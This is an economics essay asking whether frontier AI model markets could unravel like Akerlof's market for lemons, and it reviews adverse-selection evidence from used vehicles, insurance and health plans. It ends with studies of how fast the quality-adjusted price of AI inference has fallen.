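# Are frontier AI model markets unraveling like a market for lemons? How to test it and what the evidence shows

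## How hidden quality can drag a market down

In a market for lemons, sellers know how good their products are and buyers do not. "Lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be defective, and Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. At that price the owners of the best cars keep them, so average quality falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

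Frontier AI models, the most capable language models of the day, could plausibly suffer the same trouble. A language model is a program, trained on a vast body of text, that writes answers, analysis or computer code on request. Companies commonly sell access by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. The customer sees the text that comes back, but may learn late or never whether the answer is right, whether the model on the price list wrote it, and whether the seller has changed that model since last month. These are all examples of hidden quality, meaning properties that matter to the buyer but that the buyer cannot see at the time of purchase.

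However, a market unravels only when several conditions hold at once. Hidden quality alone is not enough, and many markets with bad products and ignorant buyers last for decades.

### The argument in numbers

A new car loses a good part of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. The usual explanation was that people enjoy owning something new. Akerlof offered another explanation, that bad cars are overrepresented among those for sale because an owner who has driven a car for a while has a fair idea whether it is a lemon, and the next buyer has none. Economists call this adverse selection.

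The MIT lecture *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) gives the version with the easiest arithmetic to follow. Paintings are worth between $0 and $100,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range. Each painting is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should be sold. Owners know what their paintings are worth, but buyers can only work out the average.

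When every painting is for sale, the average one is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to a buyer, so buyers offer 75. Owners who value their paintings at more than 75 then withdraw them, which lowers the average value of the paintings left and so the price buyers will offer.

| Paintings still for sale (owner's value) | Average value to owners | Most a buyer will offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 75 |
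| 0 to 75 | 37.5 | 56.25 |
| 0 to 56.25 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| 0 to 42.2 | 21.1 | 31.6 |

Each round multiplies the offer by three quarters, and by the sixteenth round buyers offer only about 1. At any price p, the paintings for sale are worth p/2 to their owners on average, and so 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. That is less than p, so no price works. Akerlof's original example uses cars of quality 0 to 2 and the same factor of 3/2. It also ends with no trade, although buyers value every car above its owner's price. The lost gains from trade average half a unit per car, or 25 per painting on the scale above.

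The rounds only make the decline easier to explain. In the formal model, buyers foresee the whole decline, so no trade takes place. Real buyers learn from disappointing purchases, which could take years, and the theory doesn't predict when any stage will happen.

Total collapse also depends on how much buyers value the paintings and how bad the worst ones are. If buyers valued paintings at more than twice what owners do, everything would sell. If the factor stayed at 1.5 but the worst painting were worth 20 instead of 0, the price would stop falling at 60. Paintings worth 20 to 60 to their owners would stay on sale, and since their average is 40, buyers would pay 1.5 × 40 = 60. The market would lose the better half of its paintings but keep trading the rest indefinitely. Because a market can lose its best goods and still have many buyers, a large and growing number of customers is weak evidence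 that the best goods are still on sale.

Akerlof's best real-world example was medical insurance for the old. As premiums rise, healthy people drop out, the remaining customers are sicker, and premiums have to rise again. In a 1956 American survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. That fits the theory, but retirement could also explain it. Most Americans with medical insurance had it through group schemes, which usually came with a job, and most people over 65 had stopped working. Evidence for lemons markets often has more than one plausible explanation, and the AI evidence is no clearer.

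### Two kinds of AI service

With only two types of product, the market has a tipping point rather than a gradual slide. In Autor's example, good cars are worth $2,000 to buyers and their owners will sell for $1,600, while lemons are worth $1,000 to buyers and their owners will sell for $800. Good cars stay on the market as long as lemons make up no more than 40 percent of the cars.

Now take AI services, with invented figures. A good service is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 60 to supply. A poor one is worth 40 and costs 10. Both deserve to exist, since each is worth more than it costs, and the good one creates the larger gain (40 against 30). Let g be the share of sellers who are good. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most

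100g + 40(1 − g) = 40 + 60g.

A good seller needs at least 60 to stay in business, so good sellers stay only while 40 + 60g ≥ 60, or while they make up at least a third of the market (g ≥ 1/3).

When half the sellers are good, buyers offer 70 and every seller makes money. When only 30 percent are good, the offer is 58, so the good sellers lose 2 on every sale and leave. Buyers then know that only poor services remain and offer 40. A market with 34 percent good sellers would look almost the same from outside as one with 32 percent, but the good sellers would stay only in the first.

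Strictly, g is what buyers believe the share to be. If they overestimate it, customers of poor sellers overpay, but the market doesn't unravel because the price stays high enough to keep good sellers in it.

The example needs four conditions, and it fails in a different way without each of them.

- Buyers cannot see quality before they pay. If they could, the market would split in two, with good services selling for somewhere between 60 and 100 and poor ones for somewhere between 10 and 40.
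- Sellers can see it. When both sides are equally ignorant, good sellers have no special reason to leave, and Akerlof showed that trade then goes ahead. This condition is shakier for AI than for cars, because developers may not know their own models' goals.
- Quality costs more to supply, and enough more to matter. Were the good service to cost 35 instead of 60, its sellers would stay even at the rock-bottom offer of 40.
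- Nothing separates the types: no reputation, no guarantee, no test that buyers trust.

The last condition often fails, usually because someone has worked to make it fail. Akerlof listed remedies such as guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which give a disappointed customer something to avoid next time; chains; and the licensing of doctors and barbers. Chain restaurants at the time were mostly on highways between cities, where they served travelers who didn't know the area, while locals knew better places. Autor added that if nobody in a market were trying to solve the lemons problem, that would be a reason to doubt the problem existed. By that reasoning, the presence of many testers, certifiers and warranties shows that people worry about hidden quality, but not that quality is falling.

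### Sellers who choose

The owner of a used car decides whether to sell it, but not whether it is a lemon. In much of the AI market, sellers also control quality. A company can serve a smaller model, cut the time the model spends on each answer or skip a round of testing, and it can decide to do so after seeing what customers reward.

The result changes if sellers can choose their quality. In the example, with half the market good and the offer at 70, a good seller earns 10 per sale and a poor one earns 60. A good seller who switches to poor quality therefore gains 50, and this is true at any price because the buyer pays the same either way. The one-third threshold no longer protects the market, even if nine sellers in ten are good. Economists usually call this kind of hidden choice "moral hazard" and keep "adverse selection" for types that are fixed in advance.

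Hidden quality can drag a market down by two routes. If each seller's quality is fixed, good sellers leave, and an observer can count the departures. If sellers can choose their quality, the same names stay on the price list while the products get worse. Lemons-style unraveling covers both routes. Buyers who cannot see quality pay only for the average, better sellers leave or cut quality, and the average falls again. Statistical tests for adverse selection often have difficulty distinguishing the two routes.

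### What the buyer learns afterwards

So far we have assumed that each buyer buys only once. Most customers of AI services come back daily, so whether hidden quality drags the market down depends heavily on what they can learn about quality between purchases.

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers discover their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that buyers already know what petrol is like, inspect clothes before paying, and find out about wine, an experience good, by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example, because even when the car runs again, the owner doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

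*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can exploit this. Undertreatment is providing a cheap fix when the problem needs an expensive one. Overtreatment is providing an expensive fix when a cheap one would do. Overcharging is providing the cheap fix the problem needs but billing for an expensive one. Which of these a customer is exposed to depends on what they can check. A driver who pays only if the car runs rules out undertreatment, and one who asks to see the old part makes overcharging difficult. The paper also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. This suggests overtreatment, though doctors' families may differ from other patients in more than their ability to judge a diagnosis.

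All three have AI counterparts. A seller can send a hard question to a weak model, spend thousands of billable tokens on an easy one, or answer an easy one with a small model and bill for a large one. Whether an answer is an experience good or a credence good depends partly on who is reading it. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, but someone who asks for a summary of a contract because the contract is too hard to read may never learn that the summary left out a clause.

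Repeat purchases can keep the quality of experience goods high without legal enforcement, but only if the price is far enough above cost. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows this even under assumptions that favor reputation: a cheated customer tells everyone at once, everyone remembers, and the cheat cannot come back under another name. At the ordinary competitive price, which only just covers the cost of good quality, honest future sales bring no profit, so a seller has nothing to lose and always gains by cheating. Quality holds only when the future profits a cheat would forfeit are worth more than the one-time gain.

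Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, put a size on that margin. Write p for the price of the good product, c for its cost, c₀ for the cost of the worst thing the seller could pass off in its place, and r for the interest rate over one period, with buyers discovering the quality of each purchase by the next period. A seller who cheats once and quits takes p − c₀. A seller who stays honest for ever earns p − c each period, a stream worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r today. Honesty pays when the stream is at least as large as the grab, and rearranging gives

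p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

For the AI services above, that is 60 + 50r. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the good service needs a price of about 60.40 if customers notice a bad service within a month, 65 if they take a year, and 70.50 if they take two years. Nobody will pay more than 70 for the good service, because a buyer can always get an openly poor one at its cost of 10 and come out 30 ahead. So if customers take two years to notice, the good service can't sell at the price it needs.

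A low chance of detection has the same effect as a delay in detection. If cheating is detected with probability d in each period, r in the formula becomes r/d. With monthly purchases and a one-in-fifty chance of detection each month, the required price rises to about 80, and the market for good services disappears again. As d approaches zero, the product becomes a pure credence good and no premium is large enough. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase.

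In these models, a quality premium, the extra price buyers pay for a product they believe to be better, therefore keeps sellers honest. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), the published version of the argument, also treats the premium as repayment for the lean early period in which a new seller builds a reputation, so it isn't all profit. A minimum standard raises c₀, which shrinks the premium because a seller who cheats then saves less.

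Some of these assumptions may not hold in a young, fast-growing market. Klein and Leffler note that a steady inflow of new customers who don't know which sellers have cheated makes cheating more profitable, so the premium has to be higher. A cheating seller must also be unable to expand enormously before customers find out. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the limit is about a twentyfold expansion, which a furniture maker couldn't reach but a software seller might. Most importantly, customers must know whose product they have bought. If they don't, bad quality reduces future sales for the whole industry, and the seller responsible bears only a small part of the loss.

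### The other unraveling

Economists also use "unraveling" for an opposite, beneficial process in which sellers reveal their quality. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) describes a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. Buyers infer that a box labeled "at least six apples" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. They likewise infer that an unlabeled box is empty. Because reasonable buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, the seller discloses the exact number.

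Autor's paintings example shows how similar the two processes are. Suppose that owners can get a free and trustworthy appraisal. Those with paintings worth more than 75 to them get one, which cuts the value of an unappraised painting to 56.25. Owners above 56.25 then get an appraisal too, and the figure drops to 42.2. These are the same numbers as in the table, but here the good paintings sell at their full value while the price of unappraised paintings collapses. The outcome depends on whether a credible appraisal exists and what it costs. At a fee of 5, only paintings worth 10 or more to their owners are worth appraising, and the rest do not sell.

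In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that players in a simple laboratory game disclosed less than theory predicts. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and informed players earned more when the guess was high. In theory, everyone with a 2 or higher reports it, so silence means 1. Players did not reach that outcome in 45 rounds. Guessers guessed too high when no number was reported, and informed players took advantage by withholding middling numbers. Revealing the true number after each round brought play closer to the prediction, as did publishing how often players had reported each number. The standard game deliberately withheld such feedback because buyers of many real goods get none (the researchers mention salad dressing,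 whose eaters cannot taste the nutritional content). On this theory, customers should count an AI company's silence about a test result against it, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that they do.

### Who sells what

At least four kinds of business sell AI model output, in separate markets, and these conditions hold to different degrees in each.

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek train the models. They sell subscriptions and metered access under their own names to customers who return constantly and can leave, which is close to the setting in which reputation works. Developers know things their customers don't, including the details of training, the results of unpublished tests and any change they make to a model after launch.

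Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Companies that run these open-weight models and sell access to them are called inference providers. Several providers may offer the same model, so they compete hard on price, and the product carries the developer's name rather than theirs. A provider can save money by, for instance, running the model at lower numerical precision, and a customer would have trouble noticing a small loss of quality. Since the providers all start from the same model, differences in quality between them are almost entirely chosen.

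Resellers, which sell access to another company's model with or without permission, fit Klein and Leffler's assumptions least well. An unauthorized reseller can close and reopen under a new name. It also has an obvious opportunity for model substitution, which means selling access to a named model while secretly running a cheaper or altered one.

Application vendors buy access to a model, usually by renting it, and sell a product built on it, such as a coding assistant or a legal research tool. They can be far more expert than their customers, with their own tests and enough volume to notice a decline. In Akerlof's theory, such experts are merchants who can recognize a good car, guarantee it, and profit from the gap between what owners will accept and what the public will pay. A vendor that does this well reveals quality that its customers could never have checked themselves. But a vendor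 can also swap in a cheaper model without telling anyone, leaving the customer, like the buyer of paintings, unable to judge the quality of what they are buying.

Quality problems in one layer of the market can spread to another. A customer who gets poor answers from a counterfeit of a well-known model will probably blame the real model's developer, which then loses sales over quality it didn't control.

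## Deciding in advance what would count as unraveling

Someone who already believes that AI markets are unraveling can fit almost any news to that belief. They can read a price cut as buyers refusing to pay for quality, and a price rise as sellers exploiting customers who can't judge it. Before looking at the data, an investigator should therefore write down what unraveling would produce, what else could produce the same result, and which further observation would distinguish the two explanations.

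Akerlof's model suggests five signs to look for. The last row of the table gives a sign against unraveling, because a fair test also needs results that would count against the theory.

| Sign | Rival explanation | What to expect if the sign means what it seems to | What to expect if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quality premium shrinks | Falling costs, or a price war | Buyers who cannot test models stop paying extra for better ones, but buyers who can test them still pay | Both groups pay less, and the cheaper models perform as well as before |
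| Better sellers leave or cut quality | A price war that weak companies lose | The companies that leave had better products than the ones that stay | The companies that leave offered the least for the money |
| Delivered quality falls while price and description stay the same | A shortage of computing power | The fall lasts, and is largest where customers cannot check | The fall comes at busy times and ends when new computers arrive |
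| Buyers withdraw | Changing tastes | Disappointed buyers leave, and a trustworthy guarantee brings them back | Satisfied buyers leave too, and a guarantee makes no difference |
| Products on sale are worse than similar ones kept off the market | Buyers who knowingly choose something cheaper | Buyers discover the difference later and regret the purchase | Buyers knew, paid less and are content |
| The quality premium survives (a sign against unraveling) | Brand loyalty | A brand loses its premium when its measured quality slips | The premium stays whatever happens to quality |

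The quality premium needs the most careful interpretation because it can shrink in a healthy market. In the earlier example of two AI services, the good one costs 60 to supply and the poor one 10. If buyers can tell them apart and competition pushes both prices down to cost, the good service sells for 50 more. If better chips then halve both costs, the premium falls to 25, even though the good service is as good as before and no seller has deceived anyone.

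A shortage of computing power is hard to separate from unraveling because it can lead to it. A company that runs short of computers and quietly serves a weaker model has cut hidden quality, whatever its reason. If it restores the better model once it has the capacity, the shortage was probably the whole explanation. But if customers never noticed, the company has learned that it can save money this way and may keep serving the weaker model.

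No single sign is enough to establish unraveling. A market can lose the better half of its goods and then settle, as one version of the paintings market did. Unraveling repeats, so the evidence for it should include a second round, in which buyers lower their offers again because average quality has fallen. One round shows only that hidden quality is harming the market.

### Used trucks and cars

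Economists have been looking for these signs in second-hand vehicles since the early 1980s. Bond's *A Direct Test of the "Lemons" Model* (1982) used a 1977 US census survey of pickup trucks because it included repair records, which were lacking for used cars. If owners tend to sell their lemons, trucks bought used should need more repairs than trucks of the same age and mileage that their owners bought new. *The Market for Used Cars* (Emons and Sheldon, 2002) reports that Bond's paper and a 1984 follow-up found no such difference among trucks less than ten years old. Among older trucks, those that had recently changed hands did need more repairs.

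Even a clear difference would not have settled the matter. Emons and Sheldon point out that buyers may know they are getting a worse vehicle and accept it because they mind the risk and the repair bills less than the seller does. A mechanic, for example, might knowingly buy a bad truck if the price reflects its condition. So a test also has to show that buyers didn't know what they were getting.

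Emons and Sheldon tried this with all the 1985 cars registered in the Swiss canton of Basel-City between 1985 and 1991. The canton inspects every car periodically for safety, and some sales require an extra inspection, so its records cover both cars that were being sold and cars that weren't. After adjusting for mileage and engine type, they found that a privately sold car was 27 percent more likely to have a defect than a car at its routine inspection. A car sold by a dealer was 10 percent less likely to have one, probably because dealers find and fix faults before the inspection.

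To find out what buyers had known, Emons and Sheldon looked at how soon people resold their cars. Someone who unknowingly buys a lemon discovers this over time and tries to get rid of it, so the chance of resale should be highest fairly early and then decline. Buyers who knew the car's condition from the start would not have this reason to resell. In the Basel records, the chance of resale did decline the longer someone had owned a car, and better cars were less likely to go back on sale soon after purchase. Part of this pattern could be due to people who change cars often. Emons and Sheldon concluded that sellers did know more than buyers, but that the lemons problem was not widespread.

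*Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* (Genesove, 1993) used prices instead. For example, if two people offer you apples that look the same, it is better to buy from the one who hates apples and inherited an orchard, because that person is selling both good and bad apples. Someone who loves apples and has few trees will keep the good ones.

Car dealers differ in much the same way. American dealers who sell new cars also take older cars as part payment. Many of these older cars don't suit their showrooms, so the dealers send them to wholesale auctions whether they are good or bad. Dealers who sell only used cars have more use for an old car and can be choosier about which ones they auction. Bidders have about a minute and a half for each car and can't test-drive it, so it helps them to know which type of dealer is selling.

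Genesove surveyed new-car and used-car dealers in the area about what share of their trade-ins they sold wholesale, and 83 replied. For 1984 cars, then five years old, new-car dealers sold an average of 55 percent wholesale and used-car dealers 28 percent. For 1987 and 1988 cars, the shares hardly differed. If bidders were allowing for lemons, new-car dealers should therefore get higher prices than used-car dealers for 1984 and 1985 cars, but not for the newest ones.

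The winning bids on 893 cars only partly fit this prediction. As predicted, new-car dealers got 17 percent more, or about $400, for 1984 cars and no reliable premium on 1987 and 1988 cars. But their premium on 1985 cars was only 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. For 1984 and 1985 together, a pattern this strong would turn up about 11 percent of the time in a market with no adverse selection, and Genesove called the evidence weak.

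Genesove checked whether new-car dealers simply bring cars that look better to everyone at the auction. Their cars had about the same mileage and book value as the others, although more of them had had only one owner. The design is a good model for AI because it predicted where a premium should be missing as well as where it should appear, so the 1985 result could count against the theory.

### Car insurance and health plans

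In insurance the roles are reversed, because the customer may know more than the seller about how likely a claim is. The equivalent of a lemon is a customer who will cost the insurer more than it expects. In *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000), Chiappori and Salanié asked whether young French drivers who bought more cover had more accidents than drivers who bought less but looked the same to the insurer.

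The comparison depends on the drivers looking the same to the insurer. Someone with a fast new car may buy fuller cover and also crash more often, but the insurer can see the car and charge for it. A link between cover and crashes is evidence of hidden information only if it remains after allowing for everything the insurer knew. Similarly, if buyers know that a cheap AI model is worse than an expensive one, the difference in quality is not evidence of hidden information.

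Chiappori and Salanié found no link between how much cover drivers had and how often they had accidents. This is evidence against both adverse selection, where risky drivers choose more cover, and moral hazard, where well-covered drivers take less care, because either would produce a link. It doesn't rule out either one, because cautious people may buy more insurance and also drive more carefully, which could cancel the effect. In *Asymmetric information in insurance*, Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues extended the test to more general conditions and did find a positive link in a French dataset. Some tests on other kinds of insurance have found a link, and others have not.

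*Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) describes the clearest case of a full collapse, which occurred among the health plans Harvard University offered its staff. Until 1994, Harvard heavily subsidized the most generous plan. A family paid about $500 a year more for it than for a cheaper plan, and about 20 percent of members chose it. In 1995, Harvard began paying the same amount toward every plan and left employees to cover the difference. The extra cost of the generous plan rose to about $1,000 a year for a family, and healthier people started to leave.

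Unions representing about 3,000 of the 10,000 full-time employees did not accept the new rule until 1996, which gave Cutler and Reber a comparison group. In 1995 the generous plan's share fell by four percentage points among employees under the new rule and hardly changed among the others. Changing tastes are therefore a poor explanation, since tastes would have had to change in only one group.

The loop repeated within a year. Those who left the plan after 1994 were on average four years younger than those who stayed, so the plan now had a costlier mix of members and lost money. The insurer raised the premium by about 16 percent after inflation. This increase and the new rule raised the extra cost for a family to about $2,000, and enrollment fell to 8 percent. Cutler and Reber also found from the insurer's data that members who left at the end of 1995 had spent 20 percent less than average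 on medical care that year, while those who stayed had spent 11 percent more. The unraveling took three years, ending when the plan lost money again and Harvard and the insurer agreed to close it.

Harvard knew how old its employees were, but because it didn't adjust its payments for age, the effect was the same as if it hadn't known. Employees still had a similar option after the collapse, because three of the remaining plans let members choose coverage for outside doctors, and 7 percent did so in 1997. Cutler and Reber put the loss from adverse selection at 2 to 4 percent of health spending. Over the same period, tougher bargaining and competition cut the premiums Harvard faced by 5 to 8 percent, mostly by reducing insurers' profits. Customers can therefore get a better deal overall even as a market loses its best product, so falling prices don't rule out unraveling.

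Cutler and Zeckhauser (1998), in *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, compared Harvard with the agency that buys insurance for state and local employees in Massachusetts. The agency's generous plan was losing healthy members too. Families who left it for a cheaper plan had been spending about a third less than its average family. But the state paid 85 to 90 percent of the premium for whichever plan an employee chose, so the generous plan cost employees only about $600 a year extra. The agency also worked hard to reduce the plan's costs. Enrollment slipped from about 30 percent to 27 percent by 1997, and the plan survived, though Cutler and Zeckhauser thought adverse selection could still destroy it if the agency stopped protecting it.

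### Why full collapse is rarer than adverse selection

The conditions for a lemons market are common, and economists have found signs of adverse selection in unexpected places. Among the studies that Emons and Sheldon review, Lehn (1984) found that baseball players who joined new teams as free agents spent more time injured than players who re-signed with their old ones. Chezum and Wimmer (1997) found that at auctions of young racehorses, sellers who also race horses, and so can keep the most promising ones, got lower prices than breeders who sell all of theirs. But teams still sign free agents, and people still buy racehorses at auction.

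Used-car markets have held up as well. *The Markup for Lemons*, a history of the American and British markets from about 1953 to 1973, found lemons effects in some periods and not in others. These effects grew as cars aged, and dealers withdrew from trading older cars, but the trade as a whole kept going. *Lemons in the used car market*, a dissertation that allows for leasing and certified used cars, did not find even the basic sign of a lemons problem, since cars bought used needed no more spending on maintenance than cars of a similar age bought new. One likely reason these markets survive is that sellers find ways to prove quality. *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Seller Disclosure* (Lewis, 2007) argued that eBay could build a large online market in used cars because sellers limited the lemons problem by choosing to post information about their cars.

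These studies probably make markets look sturdier than they are. Economists can collect prices and repair records only where people are still trading, so they have little data on markets that collapsed early or never got started. Harvard's plan is an exception because the university and the insurer had records of the people who left.

With that reservation, an investigator should expect some adverse selection in AI markets and ask for stronger evidence before calling it unraveling. It also makes sense to look at each part of the market separately, because the damage in the vehicle studies was mostly in one segment, such as the oldest trucks or private sales. An average over all AI services could miss a collapse among unauthorized resellers, and a scandal among resellers would be poor evidence about developers.

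### When nothing could count against the claim

A defender of the unraveling theory can easily explain away any test result. If models do better on every test, the defender can say that companies are improving what customers can see and neglecting what they can't, and if models do worse, that the decline has become visible. When the theory is allowed to fit both results, we can't use the tests to learn whether it is true.

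Anyone who would treat a decline in visible quality as evidence of unraveling must treat the absence of a decline as evidence against it. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the market is unraveling. She expects visible quality to fall with a probability of 30 percent if it is unraveling and 10 percent if it isn't. If visible quality falls, the probability of unraveling rises to 75 percent. If visible quality holds steady or improves, the probability drops to about 44 percent. This drop is small because visible quality would probably have held up in either case.

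The defender's reply contains a sensible idea, since sellers who can choose their quality have a reason to save money on quality that nobody checks. Insurers have a similar incentive. Cutler and Zeckhauser note that a health club discount attracts healthy customers while an excellent cancer program attracts expensive ones, so plans may offer less cancer care than people would be willing to pay for.

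But hidden quality can also be better than advertised. In 1994 the Massachusetts agency looked into the mental health services of ten of its plans. All ten told members that they offered the minimum the state required, but eight gave more generous help in critical cases and kept quiet about it to avoid attracting people who would need it. Nobody could have worked that out from the incentive to cut corners without checking what the plans provided.

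The remedy is to test qualities that are hidden at purchase but become known later. Truck repairs, early resales in Basel and the medical bills of Harvard's staff were all qualities of this kind. AI services have them too. A customer may not know today whether a model's factual claim is right or whether its code has a security hole, but often somebody will know within a year. An investigator can therefore predict now what people will later find if the market is unraveling, and what they will find if it isn't.

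Sellers should not know in advance which items an investigator will check. Dealers in Basel seem to have repaired their cars before the safety inspection, so the results may show how well they prepared for it rather than how good their cars were in other respects.

Comparing qualities that customers discover after different delays also gives some evidence about qualities they never discover. In Shapiro's formula, the longer customers take to notice bad quality, the higher the premium a seller needs to stay honest. If AI markets are unraveling, quality should therefore hold up best in things customers discover within days and worst in things they discover after a year or more. If an investigator finds this pattern, it is reasonable to suspect that quality is even worse in things customers never discover. If quality holds up equally well at every delay, that suspicion loses much of its support,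 though a company might still behave well where discovery is possible and badly where it is not. Some properties of a model, perhaps including its goals, may be impossible for customers to discover, and the market evidence leaves the question open for those.

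## Separating cheaper from worse in falling AI prices

A lower price alone doesn't show whether an AI model has become cheaper to run or has been replaced by a worse one. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $6 to supply, and a year later it charges $7. Better chips and software may have cut its cost to $3. Competition may have forced it to accept a margin of $1 while its cost stayed at $6. Or it may have switched to a smaller, worse model that costs $3 to run. The company earns $4 with either the better chips and software or the worse model, so even its profits wouldn't show which one explains the lower price.

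A falling price therefore says nothing about unraveling until an investigator has found a way to hold quality still.

### The price of a fixed score

The quality-adjusted price is the price of reaching a fixed level of measured performance. To compute it, researchers pick a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and record the price of the cheapest model on the market that reaches that score at each date. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of these prices, and the slope gives a yearly rate such as "five times cheaper".

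Suppose last year's best model scored 60 on some test and cost $10 per million tokens. This year a small model also scores 60 and costs $2, while a new flagship scores 80 and costs $15. If customers send 60 percent of their tokens to the flagship and the rest to the small model, they pay an average of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 2 = $9.80 per million tokens. The average price has barely changed and the best model's price has risen by half, but a model that scores 60 now costs a fifth as much as it did last year.

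Suppose instead that the only model selling for $2 scores 40, and a score of 60 still costs $10. If most customers move to the $2 model, the average price falls sharply, but the quality-adjusted price doesn't fall. The method therefore accounts for any loss of quality that the test can detect, but when the test misses a loss, the lower price looks like a real price cut.

### How fast the price of a fixed score has fallen

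*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, applied this method to six benchmarks. On one of them, a set of PhD-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33 percent and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, counting three tokens of input for each token of output. Within a year Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, matched that score for $0.50. In December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 percent for $0.12. The fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year, while using only the first and last prices gives a factor of about 27. A score of 33 percent is also a low threshold, because each question has four options and guessing would score about 25 percent.

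Across all the benchmarks and milestones, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The highest rates come from short stretches of data. For example, the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions fell from $6.00 to $0.18 between June 2024 and February 2025. That is a 33-fold drop in under eight months, and the annual rate exceeds 250-fold only if we assume the same pace for a full year.

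In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. They counted the tokens each model used on a benchmark, multiplied that count by the lowest price anyone charged, and estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a careful buyer would ignore the others.

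The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, the estimate was 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so it is consistent with no fall. Buyers who didn't shop around gained less. Among all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the cost of a given science score fell by a factor of only about 1.2 a year.

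Pricing the whole run matters because reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and customers are billed for it. Epoch left these models out of its 2025 estimates because their price per token is a poor guide to what an answer costs. Token prices can rise while the cost of a run falls, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To get about 27 percent right, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost roughly three times as much, but the whole run cost about a third as much. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

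Gundlach and colleagues give two more reasons for their lower estimates. They had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and they left out the first years of the technology, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The second reason is doubtful. When Epoch dropped its data from before January 2024, its median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, so prices fell more slowly in the early period. The difference in dates can explain the gap between the estimates only if the decline slowed sharply during 2025.

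The rate of decline also depends on the performance milestone, so a single rate quoted for "AI prices" applies to a particular level of performance, even if that level isn't stated. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

Epoch has since moved toward the lower figures. In its 2026 article, it estimated that prices fall by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year and described the 2025 estimate as less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned their models to the tests. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold fall year over year.

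A third approach tracks prices within market tiers without using scores. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models, while flagship prices showed almost no steady trend. Flagship prices look flat partly because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls far enough leaves the tier.

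| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 estimate | Tokens from the cheapest model above a given score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5 to 10 times |
| Du | Tokens in each price tier, whatever the score | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 times (economy), 1.6 times (mid-priced), no clear trend (flagship) |

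In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of the best available score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of any fixed score fell. Both can happen at once if, for example, running a given model gets ten times cheaper but the next few points on a test take a hundred times as much computation. The top score then costs ten times as much as before. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress over time came with higher spending per run.

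### How much hidden cuts could explain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the fall in prices. They assumed that competition keeps open-weight models' prices close to cost, so they attributed the gap between the price trends for all models and for open-weight models to shrinking margins. They then divided out the fall in hardware costs, about 30 percent a year, and called the remainder algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to build and run models.

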